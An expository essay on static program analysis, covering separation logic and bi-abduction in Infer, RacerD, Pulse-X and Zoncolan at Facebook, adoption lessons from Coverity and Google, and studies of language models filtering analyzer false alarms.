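A sound analyzer would have handled the code differently. Regehr considered Frama-C, which Airbus uses for some of its proofs and which can track intervals as Astrée does. Without needing to know where the length came from, it would compute that the length lies between 0 and 65,535, fail to prove that the message is always that long, and raise an alarm until somebody fixed the bug.

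Regehr didn't run this analysis, and somebody would first have had to describe OpenSSL's memory procedures to the tool. It might also have raised a great many other alarms, which OpenSSL's developers would have had to clear, as Airbus did. Regehr did not expect anyone to get OpenSSL through Frama-C "in a week or three". But a company founded by some of Frama-C's developers had recently used the tool on PolarSSL, another encryption library, and promised that the resulting version was free of 15 classes of error, including reads beyond the end of a buffer.

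## How Infer and Zoncolan analyse one procedure at a time

Airbus engineers could wait six hours for Astrée because they were working on one version of one program. At Facebook, a result that took six hours would often describe code that had since changed. By 2019 the company had more than 100 million lines of code behind its website and tens of millions more in its phone apps and back-end services. Programmers submitted thousands of changes a day. Facebook wanted its analyzers to post comments on each change while colleagues were still reviewing it, so an analysis had to finish in minutes.

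Facebook built two analysers, Infer and Zoncolan. Infer looks mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, and Facebook first used it on phone apps. When it released Infer in 2015, Facebook explained that a company can fix its own servers immediately, but a fix to an app takes effect only when people update it. Zoncolan looks for security holes in the website's code. Like Coverity, both tools analyse each procedure separately and rely on procedure summaries.

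### Why summaries save so much work

Astrée analyses a procedure again at every call, which can multiply the work. Suppose a program has 21 procedures and each one except the last calls the next one twice. Astrée's method would analyse the last procedure 2²⁰ times, about a million. With summaries, an analyser needs to visit each procedure only once, unless some procedures call each other in a circle, in which case it repeats those until their summaries stop changing.

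In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues call an analysis compositional if it computes its result for a program from its results for the program's parts. Such an analysis can process many procedures in parallel on different processors. It can also store its result for each procedure, called a summary, so that when a programmer edits one procedure, the analyzer has to revisit only that procedure and those that depend on it.

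Facebook measured the effect using OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed. The library had over 300,000 lines of code in 700 files, and Infer took about 27 minutes to analyse it all. After engineers changed one file, a new analysis took 41 seconds. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe how Facebook used Infer in the same way on its own apps in 2015. Infer analysed all the code every night, which could take more than four hours, and stored the summaries. During the day it used them to analyse each change, with a target of commenting within ten minutes on average.

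Separate analysis also limits the effect of code that the analyzer can't handle. An analysis that starts at the beginning of a program and follows every call may produce nothing useful after the first place where it reaches such code. A compositional analysis produces a poor summary for the difficult procedure but can still produce good summaries for others.

The analyzer has to describe a procedure without knowing what code will call it. A procedure that releases a piece of memory is safe only if the memory has not already been released. Its summary therefore has to include a precondition, a statement of what must be true before the call. Calcagno and colleagues had built an earlier analyzer that needed people to write such preconditions, and they recall studying a program for days or weeks before they could start the tool. They wanted the next tool to work out the preconditions by itself.

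### Describing separate pieces of memory

Pointers make this hard because two pointers with different names may hold the same address, which is called aliasing. A write through one pointer may then change what the program later reads through the other. After each write, an analyzer may therefore have to recheck everything it has inferred about memory to avoid relying on facts that are no longer true.

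Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids most of this work. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, explains its two main symbols. The formula x ↦ v describes a piece of memory that consists of exactly one cell, whose address is in x and whose content is v. If the content doesn't matter, one writes x ↦ –. The star, which logicians read as "and separately", joins descriptions of two pieces of memory that do not overlap. So

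x ↦ y * y ↦ x

describes two cells that point to each other. If x is 10 and y is 42, then cell 10 contains 42 and cell 42 contains 10. The formula also guarantees that x and y are different, because otherwise a single cell would have to be in both pieces. For the same reason, x ↦ v * x ↦ v is never true. With an ordinary "and" in place of the star, it would merely repeat itself.

A specification {P} C {Q} means that if P describes the memory beforehand, the code C runs without a memory error, and if it finishes, Q describes the memory afterwards. In C, the instruction free(x) releases the memory at x. Its specification is

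{x ↦ –} free(x) {emp},

where emp stands for no memory at all. This covers a single cell, while a real program has millions. The frame rule bridges the gap. If {P} C {Q} holds, then so does

{P * R} C {Q * R}

for any separate piece of memory R, as long as C doesn't change the variables that R mentions. If free(x) starts with x ↦ – * z ↦ 5, it ends with z ↦ 5. A summary can therefore describe only the memory that a procedure uses, and the rule takes care of everything else.

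### Working out what a procedure needs

Infer goes through a procedure one instruction at a time. At each step it has a description A of the memory it knows about, and the next instruction requires some memory B. Infer then looks for two unknown formulas that make this true:

A * ?missing ⊢ B * ?leftover

The symbol ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. The missing part is memory the instruction needs but Infer hasn't yet recorded, so Infer adds it to the procedure's precondition. The leftover part is memory the instruction doesn't touch. The philosopher Charles Peirce used "abduction" for guessing a hypothesis that would explain something, and Calcagno and colleagues call their version bi-abduction because it has two unknowns.

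Take a procedure release(x, y) that runs free(x) and then free(y). Infer starts by assuming nothing about memory, so the first question is

emp * ?missing ⊢ x ↦ – * ?leftover.

The missing part is x ↦ –, and nothing is left over. Infer adds x ↦ – to the precondition and continues as if it had been there from the start. After free(x), the description is emp again, and free(y) requires y ↦ –, so that is missing too. The cell at y must have existed when the procedure started, and it must be separate from the cell at x, because it is still there after free(x) has released that one. This gives the summary

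{x ↦ – * y ↦ –} release(x, y) {emp}.

Suppose another procedure has one cell, p ↦ –, and calls release(p, p). The precondition becomes p ↦ – * p ↦ –, which no memory can satisfy. Adding a missing part can't help, because a second cell at p would contradict the first. The analysis has caught a real error, since the program would release the same memory twice and could corrupt any data stored there between the two releases. It did so without analysing the body of release again, and without anyone specifying that x and y must differ. If a caller instead passes two separate cells p and q while it also holds a third cell r, the precondition is met and r ↦ – is left over. *Separation logic and bi-abduction*, in Infer's documentation, goes through an example of the same form, in which a program closes two resources one after the other.

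Loops need a further step. Suppose a procedure releases a linked list, in which each cell contains the address of the next. Each round of its loop needs another cell, so the precondition would grow forever. After two rounds the analysis therefore replaces the two linked cells with "a list of some length", and the third round adds nothing new. This replacement has the same purpose as Astrée's widening, but it is only a guess about what callers must supply. Calcagno and colleagues remark that a program that works on lists of two or three cells seldom fails on lists of four or five, but they don't rely on this. A second analysis checks whether the procedure is safe under the guessed precondition and discards the guess if it isn't.

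Earlier tools of this kind had reached programs of about 10,000 lines. Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype on a program of more than three million lines. The results were partial, and the tool could prove nothing about some procedures, but nobody had to spend weeks preparing the code.

The summaries are sound only under assumptions that phone apps break. In 2015 the mathematical model behind Infer included neither threads nor calls whose target depends on an object's type. Infer was weaker than Astrée at arithmetic, but it could handle programs that request memory as they run. Its developers warned that Infer could still miss bugs despite being sound in this limited sense.

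### A null pointer five calls away

When Infer can't prove that a procedure is safe, it may report the obstacle as a possible bug. Facebook gives an example from the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo. One procedure looked up a news feed in a database and passed the result to a second procedure, which read data from it. Infer's summary of the lookup had two possible outcomes, a valid object or null, because the database might contain no matching entry. The second procedure's precondition required a valid object, which the null outcome didn't satisfy, so Infer reported an error. A DuckDuckGo developer fixed it.

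A report about OpenSSL had the same form but a much longer explanation. The code called the procedure X509_gmtime_adj to get a time, and its next instruction read the length of the result. If a time conversion deep inside that call failed, the result would be null and the read would crash the program. Infer's explanation had 61 steps across eight procedures in six files, and 36 of those steps were inside the call to X509_gmtime_adj, which led five procedures deep. A reviewer looking only at the two instructions would have had no reason to suspect a bug. Facebook also ran Clang Static Analyzer, a free tool that follows calls within one file but not between files, and it did not find the bug.

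Infer does not trace each report back to the start of the program, and after several hours Facebook's engineers still couldn't tell whether this error could ever happen. But other OpenSSL code that used the same time conversion did check for null, which is the kind of contradiction that Engler and colleagues looked for in Linux. An OpenSSL developer added the missing check and fixed the other 14 problems that Facebook's team reported to the project in 2014.

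Bugs that involve more than one procedure are common enough to justify the extra analysis. Facebook examined 100 recent fixes in each of several categories. Most of the null pointer errors in Java code involved more than one procedure. In Objective-C, the language of its iPhone apps, more of them lay within a single procedure, partly because Facebook had written simple checks for patterns specific to that language.

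### Giving up the proof to find data races

In early 2016 researchers at Facebook began work on a tool that would prove programs free of data races (unprotected clashes between threads). Ten months later, engineers responsible for the News Feed in the Android app heard about the project. They were about to convert hundreds of classes (units of code that combine data with procedures) written for one thread to run on several. The proof tool was a year from launch, so the researchers gave up on proving that no races remained and built a simpler analyzer, RacerD, as part of Infer.

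RacerD's summary of a procedure records which data the procedure reads or writes and whether it holds a lock at the time. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) gives the example of a class with two procedures. One acquires a lock and reads a field of an object, and the other writes to the same field without acquiring any lock. Two threads could call them on the same object at the same time, so RacerD reports a race, using only the two summaries.

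RacerD misses some races because it does little to work out whether two different expressions refer to the same memory, which is called aliasing. Gorogiannis tried adding an alias analysis, and a colleague, Sam Blackshear, tried to detect objects that one procedure creates and other threads later access. Both additions raised so many false alarms that Facebook did not use them.

Gorogiannis and colleagues then looked for a theorem guaranteeing that the races RacerD reports are real, rather than that it misses none. They proved that every race reported by RacerDX, an idealized version of RacerD, can happen. The theorem's main assumptions are that the program contains no recursion and that every test in it can come out true or false.

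The second assumption, that every test can go either way, is a large one. Suppose one thread writes to a variable only when a flag is on, another writes to it only when the flag is off, and the flag never changes. The two writes can't occur in the same run, but under the assumption they can, so a report about them counts as correct under the theorem. Gorogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that RacerD can raise false alarms about code that relies on such tests, including parts of Litho, Facebook's library for building user interfaces. Facebook's Android engineers had advised them to concentrate on code with simpler locking, which made up the vast majority. The theorem therefore helps explain why RacerD did well at Facebook, but gives less reason to expect it to do as well on programs that coordinate their threads in more complicated ways.

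The theorem does not hold for RacerD itself. RacerDX made between 10 and 57 per cent fewer reports on the programs the researchers tried, but they did not establish how many of the missing reports were real races, so they did not propose replacing RacerD with RacerDX. The theorem still influenced RacerD's design. For example, if only one object can reach a piece of data, RacerD now assumes the same about everything reachable through that data. The assumption can hide a race, so a sound tool could not simply make it, but it is usually true and prevents false alarms.

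Facebook's programmers fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD reported in the year to March 2018, and the News Feed conversion went ahead. During that year, people observed only three Android races that the tool had missed, all because of mistakes in its own code. This is encouraging, but other missed races could easily have gone unnoticed, because a race may cause trouble only when two threads access the same data with particular timing.

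### A logic for proving that bugs exist

Infer's original analysis had a similar mismatch between its theory and its use. It was based on separation logic, which proves that errors are absent, but programmers wanted it to find errors. A proof can fail because the program has a bug or only because the analysis is too crude. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) points out that Infer relied on rules of thumb to decide which failures to report. Infer's developers had improved these rules by trial and error, but had no theory of why they worked.

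O'Hearn proposed incorrectness logic in 2019 to supply one. In an ordinary specification {P} C {Q}, Q must cover every state in which C can finish, and it may also cover states that never occur. In incorrectness logic, [P] C [Q] means that every state in Q is the result of some real run of C that starts in P, but Q may leave out other results.

Suppose a program reads d, which can be any digit from 0 to 9. An ordinary analysis may record only that d is between 0 and 100. If the program then divides by d−50, the analysis raises a false alarm. An analysis based on incorrectness logic may keep only the case d = 7. If the program divides by d−7, that case proves that division by zero can happen. If it divides by d−3 instead, the analysis misses the bug, but it never reports a bug that can't occur.

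Such an analyzer can therefore ignore difficult paths, or stop after a few iterations of a loop, without causing false alarms, whereas the same shortcuts would invalidate Astrée's proof.

The analyzer still has to decide which errors are worth reporting. A procedure that writes to the address in x will crash if x is null, but this is harmless if no caller ever passes null. Le and colleagues call such an error latent, and their tool, Pulse-X, keeps it in the procedure's summary without reporting it. If a second procedure always passes null to the first, the crash no longer depends on how the second procedure is called, so Pulse-X reports a manifest error there. Le and colleagues prove that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never reaches that procedure or some run from the program's start leads to the error.

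Memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, are an exception. Pulse-X reports them even when they depend on the caller, because the caller is hardly ever at fault.

Le and colleagues tested their tool, Pulse-X, on OpenSSL, as Infer's developers had done with theirs. One procedure called another, app_malloc, to request memory and immediately filled that memory with zeros. Pulse-X reported that the request could fail and return null. OpenSSL contained two procedures called app_malloc, and a maintainer replied that the report was a false alarm because app_malloc stops the program when a request fails. The steps in the report showed that this code called the other version, which did return null. The maintainer accepted this and changed that version to stop the program as well.

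In another case, Pulse-X found a leak in a complicated 426-line procedure. The researchers proposed a repair, but a maintainer worried that it might release the same memory twice and suggested a different one. When the researchers ran Pulse-X on the maintainer's version, it still found the leak. They also showed that their own repair was safe, and the maintainer adopted it.

Le and colleagues also ran Pulse-X and Infer on versions of OpenSSL from 2015 and 2021. In the older version, developers had fixed a larger share of the bugs that Pulse-X reported than of those that Infer reported. This is a fairly demanding test for Pulse-X, because OpenSSL's developers had already fixed several bugs in response to Infer's reports. Le and colleagues count 41 bugs that Pulse-X found in OpenSSL, including 15 previously unknown ones in the 2021 version that the maintainers confirmed and fixed. They also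 ran Pulse-X on ten large programs, with 2.8 million lines in total, and found its speed close to Infer's.

None of this measures how many bugs either tool missed. Several of the researchers also worked for Meta (formerly Facebook), which develops Infer. Raad (2024), in *Under-approximation for Scalable Bug Detection*, writes more cautiously that Pulse-X has a better fix rate (the share of reported issues that programmers resolve) than Infer "in certain cases". Most of Pulse-X's reports were correct, but despite its guarantee against false alarms it did raise some, all caused by guesses about what unknown code would do.

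Meta put a slightly relaxed version of the same reporting rule into Pulse, a newer analysis within Infer. According to Le and colleagues, this removed enough false alarms for Meta to turn on Pulse's null-pointer checks across millions of lines of code. Programmers then fixed tens of new bugs during code review, with a fix rate of over 80 per cent.

Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024), in *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, extended Pulse beyond safety properties by adapting incorrectness logic to prove that some runs of a program never end. Their tool found several previously unknown non-termination errors in OpenSSL and three other widely used libraries.

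### Following untrusted data through 100 million lines

Zoncolan uses taint analysis, the method that Coverity's engineers had tried to apply to Heartbleed. For a website, a visitor's request is one source of untrusted data. Facebook's website is written in Hack, a language that the company developed from PHP.

One error that Zoncolan prevents involves a form for adding a member to a group. The code took a member's identifier from the visitor's request and inserted it into the address to which the browser would send the form, without checking that the identifier was a number. An attacker could instead supply text that redirected the form to the operation for deleting an account. Anyone who submitted the harmless-looking form would then delete their own account.

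Summaries for this purpose can be very short. For a procedure that adds a prefix to a piece of text, the summary needs to record only that the result is untrusted if the input is. For one that inserts text into a form's address, the summary records that the input reaches a sensitive operation. If a third procedure takes text from a request and passes it through the first procedure to the second, Zoncolan can raise an alarm by combining the two summaries, without tracking what the text contains.

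Some calls in Hack can lead to several procedures, depending on an object's type, which Zoncolan can't determine. It considers all of them to avoid missing a path, which may add false alarms. Zoncolan works out which procedures can call which, then analyses many of them in parallel. In 2019 it could process the whole codebase of more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server.

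Zoncolan's developers chose its rules by reviewing severe security incidents at Facebook and asking how static analysis could have caught each one. Most of the errors could no longer happen, because the language or a standard library now prevented them. For instance, Facebook had adopted a way of building web pages that stops attackers from inserting their own code into a page. In the remaining incidents, untrusted data had usually travelled through several procedures to an operation that should never have received it.

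When security engineers discover a new kind of vulnerability, they and Zoncolan's developers consider whether a rule could detect it. They test a draft rule, adjust it to balance false alarms against missed bugs, and run it on the entire codebase to find existing cases. Once a rule is reliable enough, Zoncolan also applies it to each new code change. About a third of the categories had reached that stage by 2019. The others still produced reports for security engineers, who could look through longer lists with more false alarms.

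Facebook reported that Zoncolan had detected 43.3 per cent of its severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers who reported bugs for a reward. In one six-month period it stopped 211 severe problems in new changes and found 122 in existing code. The company knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have reported but didn't.

These two results are compatible because they cover different sets of bugs. The 43.3 per cent is a share of all the severe bugs that anyone found. The 11 misses include only bugs that somebody else later discovered in categories for which Zoncolan already had a rule. So most of the severe bugs that Zoncolan did not detect were probably of kinds for which it had no rule. Better tracking of data would not have found them, because somebody would first have had to think of the property to check.

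### From the 2019 figures to the present

Facebook also reported in 2019 that its programmers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged since 2014. Imperial College London's *Infer*, an account of how the university's research came to be used, describes these as 100,000 bugs found and fixed. Facebook's wording is safer, because programmers sometimes change code in response to a plausible report, as the OpenSSL developer did, without anyone knowing whether the error could have occurred. By 2019 other organisations were also using Infer, including Amazon, Mozilla, Spotify and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

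The results for RacerD and Zoncolan, and the total for Infer, all come from the company that built the tools. They are several years old, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the code is private. Later evidence about Infer mostly concerns its methods. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025), a paper on bi-abduction for loops, describes Infer as a tool that Meta has used for several years to check large codebases. Infer was therefore probably still in regular use in 2026, though an up-to-date count of fixes is harder to find.

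Even less is public about Zoncolan's recent performance. Its 43.3 per cent depended on the rules it had in 2019, the code it checked and the bugs people found by other means. All three may have changed since then, so the share in 2026 could be considerably higher or lower.

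## Getting programmers to act on the reports

At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team went through the list of issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and thought that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false, but programmers acted on almost none of the reports.

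The team then ran Infer during code review, posting its reports as comments on each change while the programmer's colleagues were discussing it. The analysis and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, but the share of reports that programmers fixed rose to over 70 per cent.

This astonished the Infer team but not Facebook's programmers, who pointed out that switching attention takes effort. Somebody who receives a report about old code has to put the current problem aside, recall how the old code works, and later pick up the original problem again. During review, programmers are already thinking about the code in question and expect comments on it. They also said that it is often hard to tell who should fix an old bug, because its author may have moved to other work or left the company, whereas a bug in a new change usually concerns the person making the change.

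Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If each report had had a 70 per cent chance of being fixed, the probability of two or fewer fixes out of 20 would be less than one in a million. But this was not a controlled trial, and the two sets of reports differed in more than their timing. The nightly list included bugs that were already in the app and hadn't caused enough trouble for anyone to fix them, while the review comments were about new code, which is easier to change because less depends on it. Programmers may also find it harder to ignore a comment that their reviewers can see. Facebook could have isolated the effect of timing by holding back a random half of the comments on new changes until the next morning.

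To comment only on new bugs, Infer compares its results before and after a change, matching reports by bug type and the parts of the message that don't depend on location. If a programmer moves a procedure to another file, its old bugs therefore don't reappear as new ones. By 2019 Facebook aimed for the analysis to finish in 15 to 20 minutes on average, including fetching and building the code.

### What Coverity's customers would accept

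Bessey and colleagues found that when more than 30 per cent of a tool's reports are false, people can easily start to ignore it and overlook the real bugs among the false reports. They also begin to dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20 per cent false reports in its established checkers. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose fewer false alarms.

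These figures come from experience with customers, not from experiments, and Facebook's nightly run failed even though its estimated rate of false reports was below 20 per cent. Which reports are false matters as well as how many. If the first three or so are false, people may give up on the tool at once. Even one silly false alarm can do damage, because an expensive tool needs an influential supporter inside the customer's company, and that person's opponents may ridicule the mistake.

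Some customers rejected correct reports. Coverity flagged code that wrote to item 4 of an array whose four items were numbered 0 to 3. The programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one place past the end, which it does not, and after a heated argument proposed that they agree to disagree. Another programmer defended code that used a piece of memory after releasing it, because nothing had requested new memory in between. Coverity's staff learned not to argue, because arguing lost sales. Instead, they tried to get as many people as possible into the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the bug and explain it.

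Other customers understood the bug and didn't mind. When a Coverity engineer asked one what would happen if the program ran into a memory error, the customer said it would crash and added, "We'll get a call."

Because programmers tended to dismiss what they didn't understand, Coverity gave up some checkers that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which were fairly easy to find but hard to explain to many users. Users have to repeat a complicated analysis in their heads before they can accept a report that depends on it. But they don't have to follow the reasoning that removes a false alarm, so Coverity could make that part of the tool much more sophisticated.

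Facebook's experience with RacerD suggests that Coverity's caution may not suit every audience. Programmers fixed only about half of the data races RacerD reported, a lower rate than for Infer's earlier analyses. But they told RacerD's developers that they valued the reports because data races are hard to track down by other means.

Coverity's customers also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after they had changed their code or upgraded the tool. Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in the set of reported bugs below 5 per cent per release. This ruled out randomised methods, which offer simple solutions to some of the hardest computing problems. Coverity also had reason to avoid time limits, because they can make results depend on the speed of the machine.

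Finding more bugs could upset customers. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them over time. Then the company upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors. The manager was furious, because the upgrade seemed to have undone his team's work and because the old version had missed so much. A manager whose bonus depends on a falling number of errors has a good reason to avoid a better analyzer. Some companies never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade just before a release, when the extra reports would have been most useful.

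Companies with more than about 1,000 reports often recorded the existing ones and fixed only new bugs. Bessey and colleagues consider this more rational than it seems, since editing code that nobody has touched for years may break something. Many companies adopted the practice independently. It has much the same effect as Infer's comments on new changes, and both leave the old bugs in place.

### Simple checks at Google, deeper ones at Facebook

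In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues report that all the analyses in wide use at Google were relatively simple. Only some teams used interprocedural analysis, in limited areas such as Android apps. The paper lists reasons why programmers ignore a tool: it is slow or separate from their normal work, it doesn't suggest what to do about its warnings, its false alarms have made them distrust it, or it reports bugs that are possible in theory but never happen in practice.

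Google therefore judges a check by what programmers do about its warnings. It calls an issue an "effective false positive" if programmers saw it and took no positive action. This includes real bugs that everybody ignores, but not mistaken warnings that lead somebody to make the code more readable.

According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must be understandable and easy to act on, produce less than 10 per cent effective false positives, and have the potential to improve the code significantly. Programmers can click "Not useful" on any report, and the team behind an unhelpful check has to improve or remove it. Sadowski and colleagues report that engineers at Google choose to fix thousands of issues a day before the code enters the codebase.

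By this measure, nearly all of the reports from Facebook's nightly run were false positives, although the team believed that more than 80 per cent were correct. Even during code review, programmers fixed just over 70 per cent of reports, leaving up to 30 per cent unresolved, about three times Google's limit. RacerD's fix rate was about 50 per cent. Google's rule would probably have kept both analyses out of general use.

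The definition is useful for deciding what to show programmers, but it doesn't account for missed bugs, so a check that only finds misspelled names could do very well on it. It also depends on programmers' judgement at the time, which can be badly wrong, as it was for some of Coverity's customers.

Facebook's main argument for deeper analysis was that missed bugs matter. In its review of recent fixes, more than half of those for null pointer errors, data races and security problems involved bugs that spanned several procedures, which simpler checks would have missed. Programmers had chosen to fix these bugs, so reporting them was useful by Google's standard too.

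Facebook also accepted more or fewer false alarms depending on who had to read the reports. Zoncolan posts its most reliable security reports directly on a code change, with an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the problem and references to past incidents. Less certain reports go to a security engineer on call, who can block the change. The rest go onto a list for security specialists, who can filter it by project or by the length of the path the data took. When a specialist finds a false alarm, Zoncolan's developers receive an explanation and try to make the analysis more precise. Overall, people acted on close to 80 per cent of the reports.

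A strict limit on false alarms makes sense for comments that every programmer has to read. It makes less sense for security holes, where missing one bug may be worse than spending many hours on unnecessary checks. It would be useless to Airbus, whose engineers must resolve every alarm to obtain a proof.

### Language models as judges of alarms

Specialists' time is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to judge the alarms instead. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an alarm that a model might clear. A program takes text from a visitor's request and puts it in a list between two fixed texts, "safe" and "moresafe". It then removes the first item and uses the second of the two left in a database command. That item is always "moresafe", so the visitor's text never reaches the database. CodeQL raises an alarm anyway because untrusted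 text went into the list, something from the list went into the command, and it doesn't track which item is which. A person can work this out by reading a few lines, and a language model often can too.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such methods at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent's own analyzer, BkCheck, scans each code change. A developer reviews every alarm, and a second person checks those that the developer considers false. In interviews, five employees estimated that each round takes about ten minutes. The researchers collected 433 alarms about null pointers, out-of-bounds accesses and divisions by zero in Tencent's advertising software. Reviewers had found that 328 were false and 105 were real. In everyday use, more than 90 per cent of alarms were false. The share in the sample was lower because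 the researchers had to leave out many false alarms for which the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable.

Simply asking a model whether an alarm was real worked badly. The four models tested were right about 40 to 55 per cent of the alarms, while dismissing every alarm would have been right 76 per cent of the time. One older machine-learning method dismissed every alarm and so found none of the real bugs.

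Methods that combined a model with static analysis did much better. The best, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to extract the conditions a run must meet to reach the error, then uses the model to check whether any run can meet them all. It removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms but also dismissed some of the real bugs. The table gives approximate numbers, calculated from the rates that Du and colleagues report.

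| Model used with LLM4PFA | Real bugs kept (of 105) | Real bugs dismissed | False alarms left (of 328) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 92 | 13 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 83 | 22 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 26 | 7 |

Tencent expected a method to keep at least 90 per cent of the real bugs, and none of these did. Du and colleagues conclude that people still need to review alarms, though a model could replace one of the two rounds of human review. This seems reasonable, but it depends on which alarms people still read. With Claude Opus 4, the filter dismisses about 321 alarms, 13 of which are real. To find those 13, somebody would have to read all 321. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 50 hours, which is most of the work the filter was supposed to save.

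The models took between 2 and 110 seconds on average to judge an alarm, depending on the method, and cost at most 12 cents per alarm. At that price, judging all 433 alarms would cost about $52, while one round of human review would take about 72 hours. The models also explain their answers, and Du and colleagues report that this cut the time a person needs to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three. However, a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could lead a hurried reviewer to dismiss a real bug.

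The methods failed most often on long functions and on code with many nested conditions. The functions behind the alarms that every method got wrong averaged about 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the rest of the sample. Null pointer alarms were the hardest and divisions by zero the easiest. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the results look good partly because most of BkCheck's alarms involve only short pieces of code. Alarms from an analyzer such as Infer, which traced one null pointer in OpenSSL to a call that goes five procedures deep, would be a harder test. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well lose fewer bugs.

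Iranmanesh and colleagues' best model, GPT-5, came slightly above Tencent's threshold, keeping 91 per cent of the real vulnerabilities among CodeQL alarms from seven open-source projects. They also found that a good benchmark result can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 on a standard set of test programs but only 0.37 on the real projects, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real vulnerabilities kept with the share of kept alarms that were real. A company should therefore test such a filter on its own alarms before using it, including enough real bugs to measure how many the filter discards.

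### When the analyzer misinforms the model

Hybrid methods give the model facts from an analyzer, some of which may be wrong. Liu and Gao studied how models respond to such facts in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with the repair, and asked models whether each function was vulnerable. They also gave the models an analyzer's notes on which checks protected each risky operation.

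In some cases Liu and Gao replaced true notes with false ones. Some were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. For example, one note described line 12 as checking whether a number was negative, when line 12 only returned an error code. Others were false alarms that a repaired function still lacked its check. The model could refute either kind of note by reading the function.

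False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model recognised 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations and sometimes improved it. Liu and Gao suggest that a claim that a check is missing makes the model look for it, while a claim that the check is present can lead the model to stop looking. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers and false assurances in only 28 per cent.

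When the model only had to compare each claim with the code, in a separate step, it rejected 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. Adding this step before the verdict, and showing the model which claims had failed, raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent on functions it had not seen before. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance. Rewording the instructions was less reliable. One version raised detection by 18 percentage points on the functions used to select it, but on new functions the gain was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

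Liu and Gao conclude that an analyzer's assurances need more checking than its alarms. This is good advice for anyone who passes both to a model, but it doesn't mean models classify alarms accurately. In the separate checking step, the DeepSeek model also rejected 45 per cent of the true warnings. This is the most harmful mistake a filter can make, because each rejection can hide a real bug. The study used invented errors and mostly short functions without their surrounding code, so the rates may differ in a working system.

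### Why a filter can destroy a proof

Tools like Coverity and BkCheck already miss some bugs. If a language model filters their reports and dismisses some real bugs, more will be missed, but the company can weigh those bugs against the time it saves. Using the same filter with a sound analyzer such as Astrée would remove the main reason for using the analyzer, which is the guarantee that it reports every error of the kinds it checks for.

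If a sound analyzer raises no alarms, the property holds under the stated assumptions. If it raises 100, any violation must be at one of those 100 places or follow from an error there, and engineers complete the proof by resolving every alarm. A model that dismisses all 100 without proof also clears the list, but any of those places could still contain a violation.

Suppose five of the 100 alarms are real and a filter has an 88 per cent chance of keeping each one, the best rate for LLM4PFA at Tencent. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it keeps all five is 0.88⁵, or about 53 per cent. A better model would improve these odds, but even a filter that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would provide only evidence, not proof. Wrongly dismissing an alarm may also hide errors later in the run, whether a person or a filter dismisses it.

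A model can still help without weakening the guarantee. It could sort the alarms so that engineers read the most likely bugs first, as long as they eventually resolve every alarm. It could also suggest how to remove a false alarm, for instance by telling Astrée to analyse each position in a table separately, as Airbus engineers did by hand. Such suggestions can't make the proof wrong, whether they come from a model or an engineer. But the model must not supply the assumptions that Astrée accepts without checking, such as the range of a sensor.

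## Judging what an analysis has established and what it missed

An analyzer may report no errors because the program has none, because somebody dismissed the alarms, or because the analyzer never checked most of the code. The report can look the same in all three cases. Anyone who relies on it, such as an aviation authority or a company buying software, should therefore ask which property the analyzer checked, in which code, and under what assumptions. They should also ask how the analyzer was tested and who dismissed which alarms.

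### What to ask about a report of no errors

Two people can use the same name for different properties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests analyzers on small programs with deliberate bugs. In one, a structure holds a 16-character array and two pointers. An instruction that should fill only the array copies enough data to fill the whole structure, so it overwrites the pointers. NIST lists this as a write outside an array. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, report that Astrée raised no alarm, and they think this is because the data stayed inside the structure. C programmers often copy whole structures on purpose, so Astrée's definition is defensible. But a reviewer who reads "no out-of-bounds writes" needs to know that the claim doesn't cover this bug.

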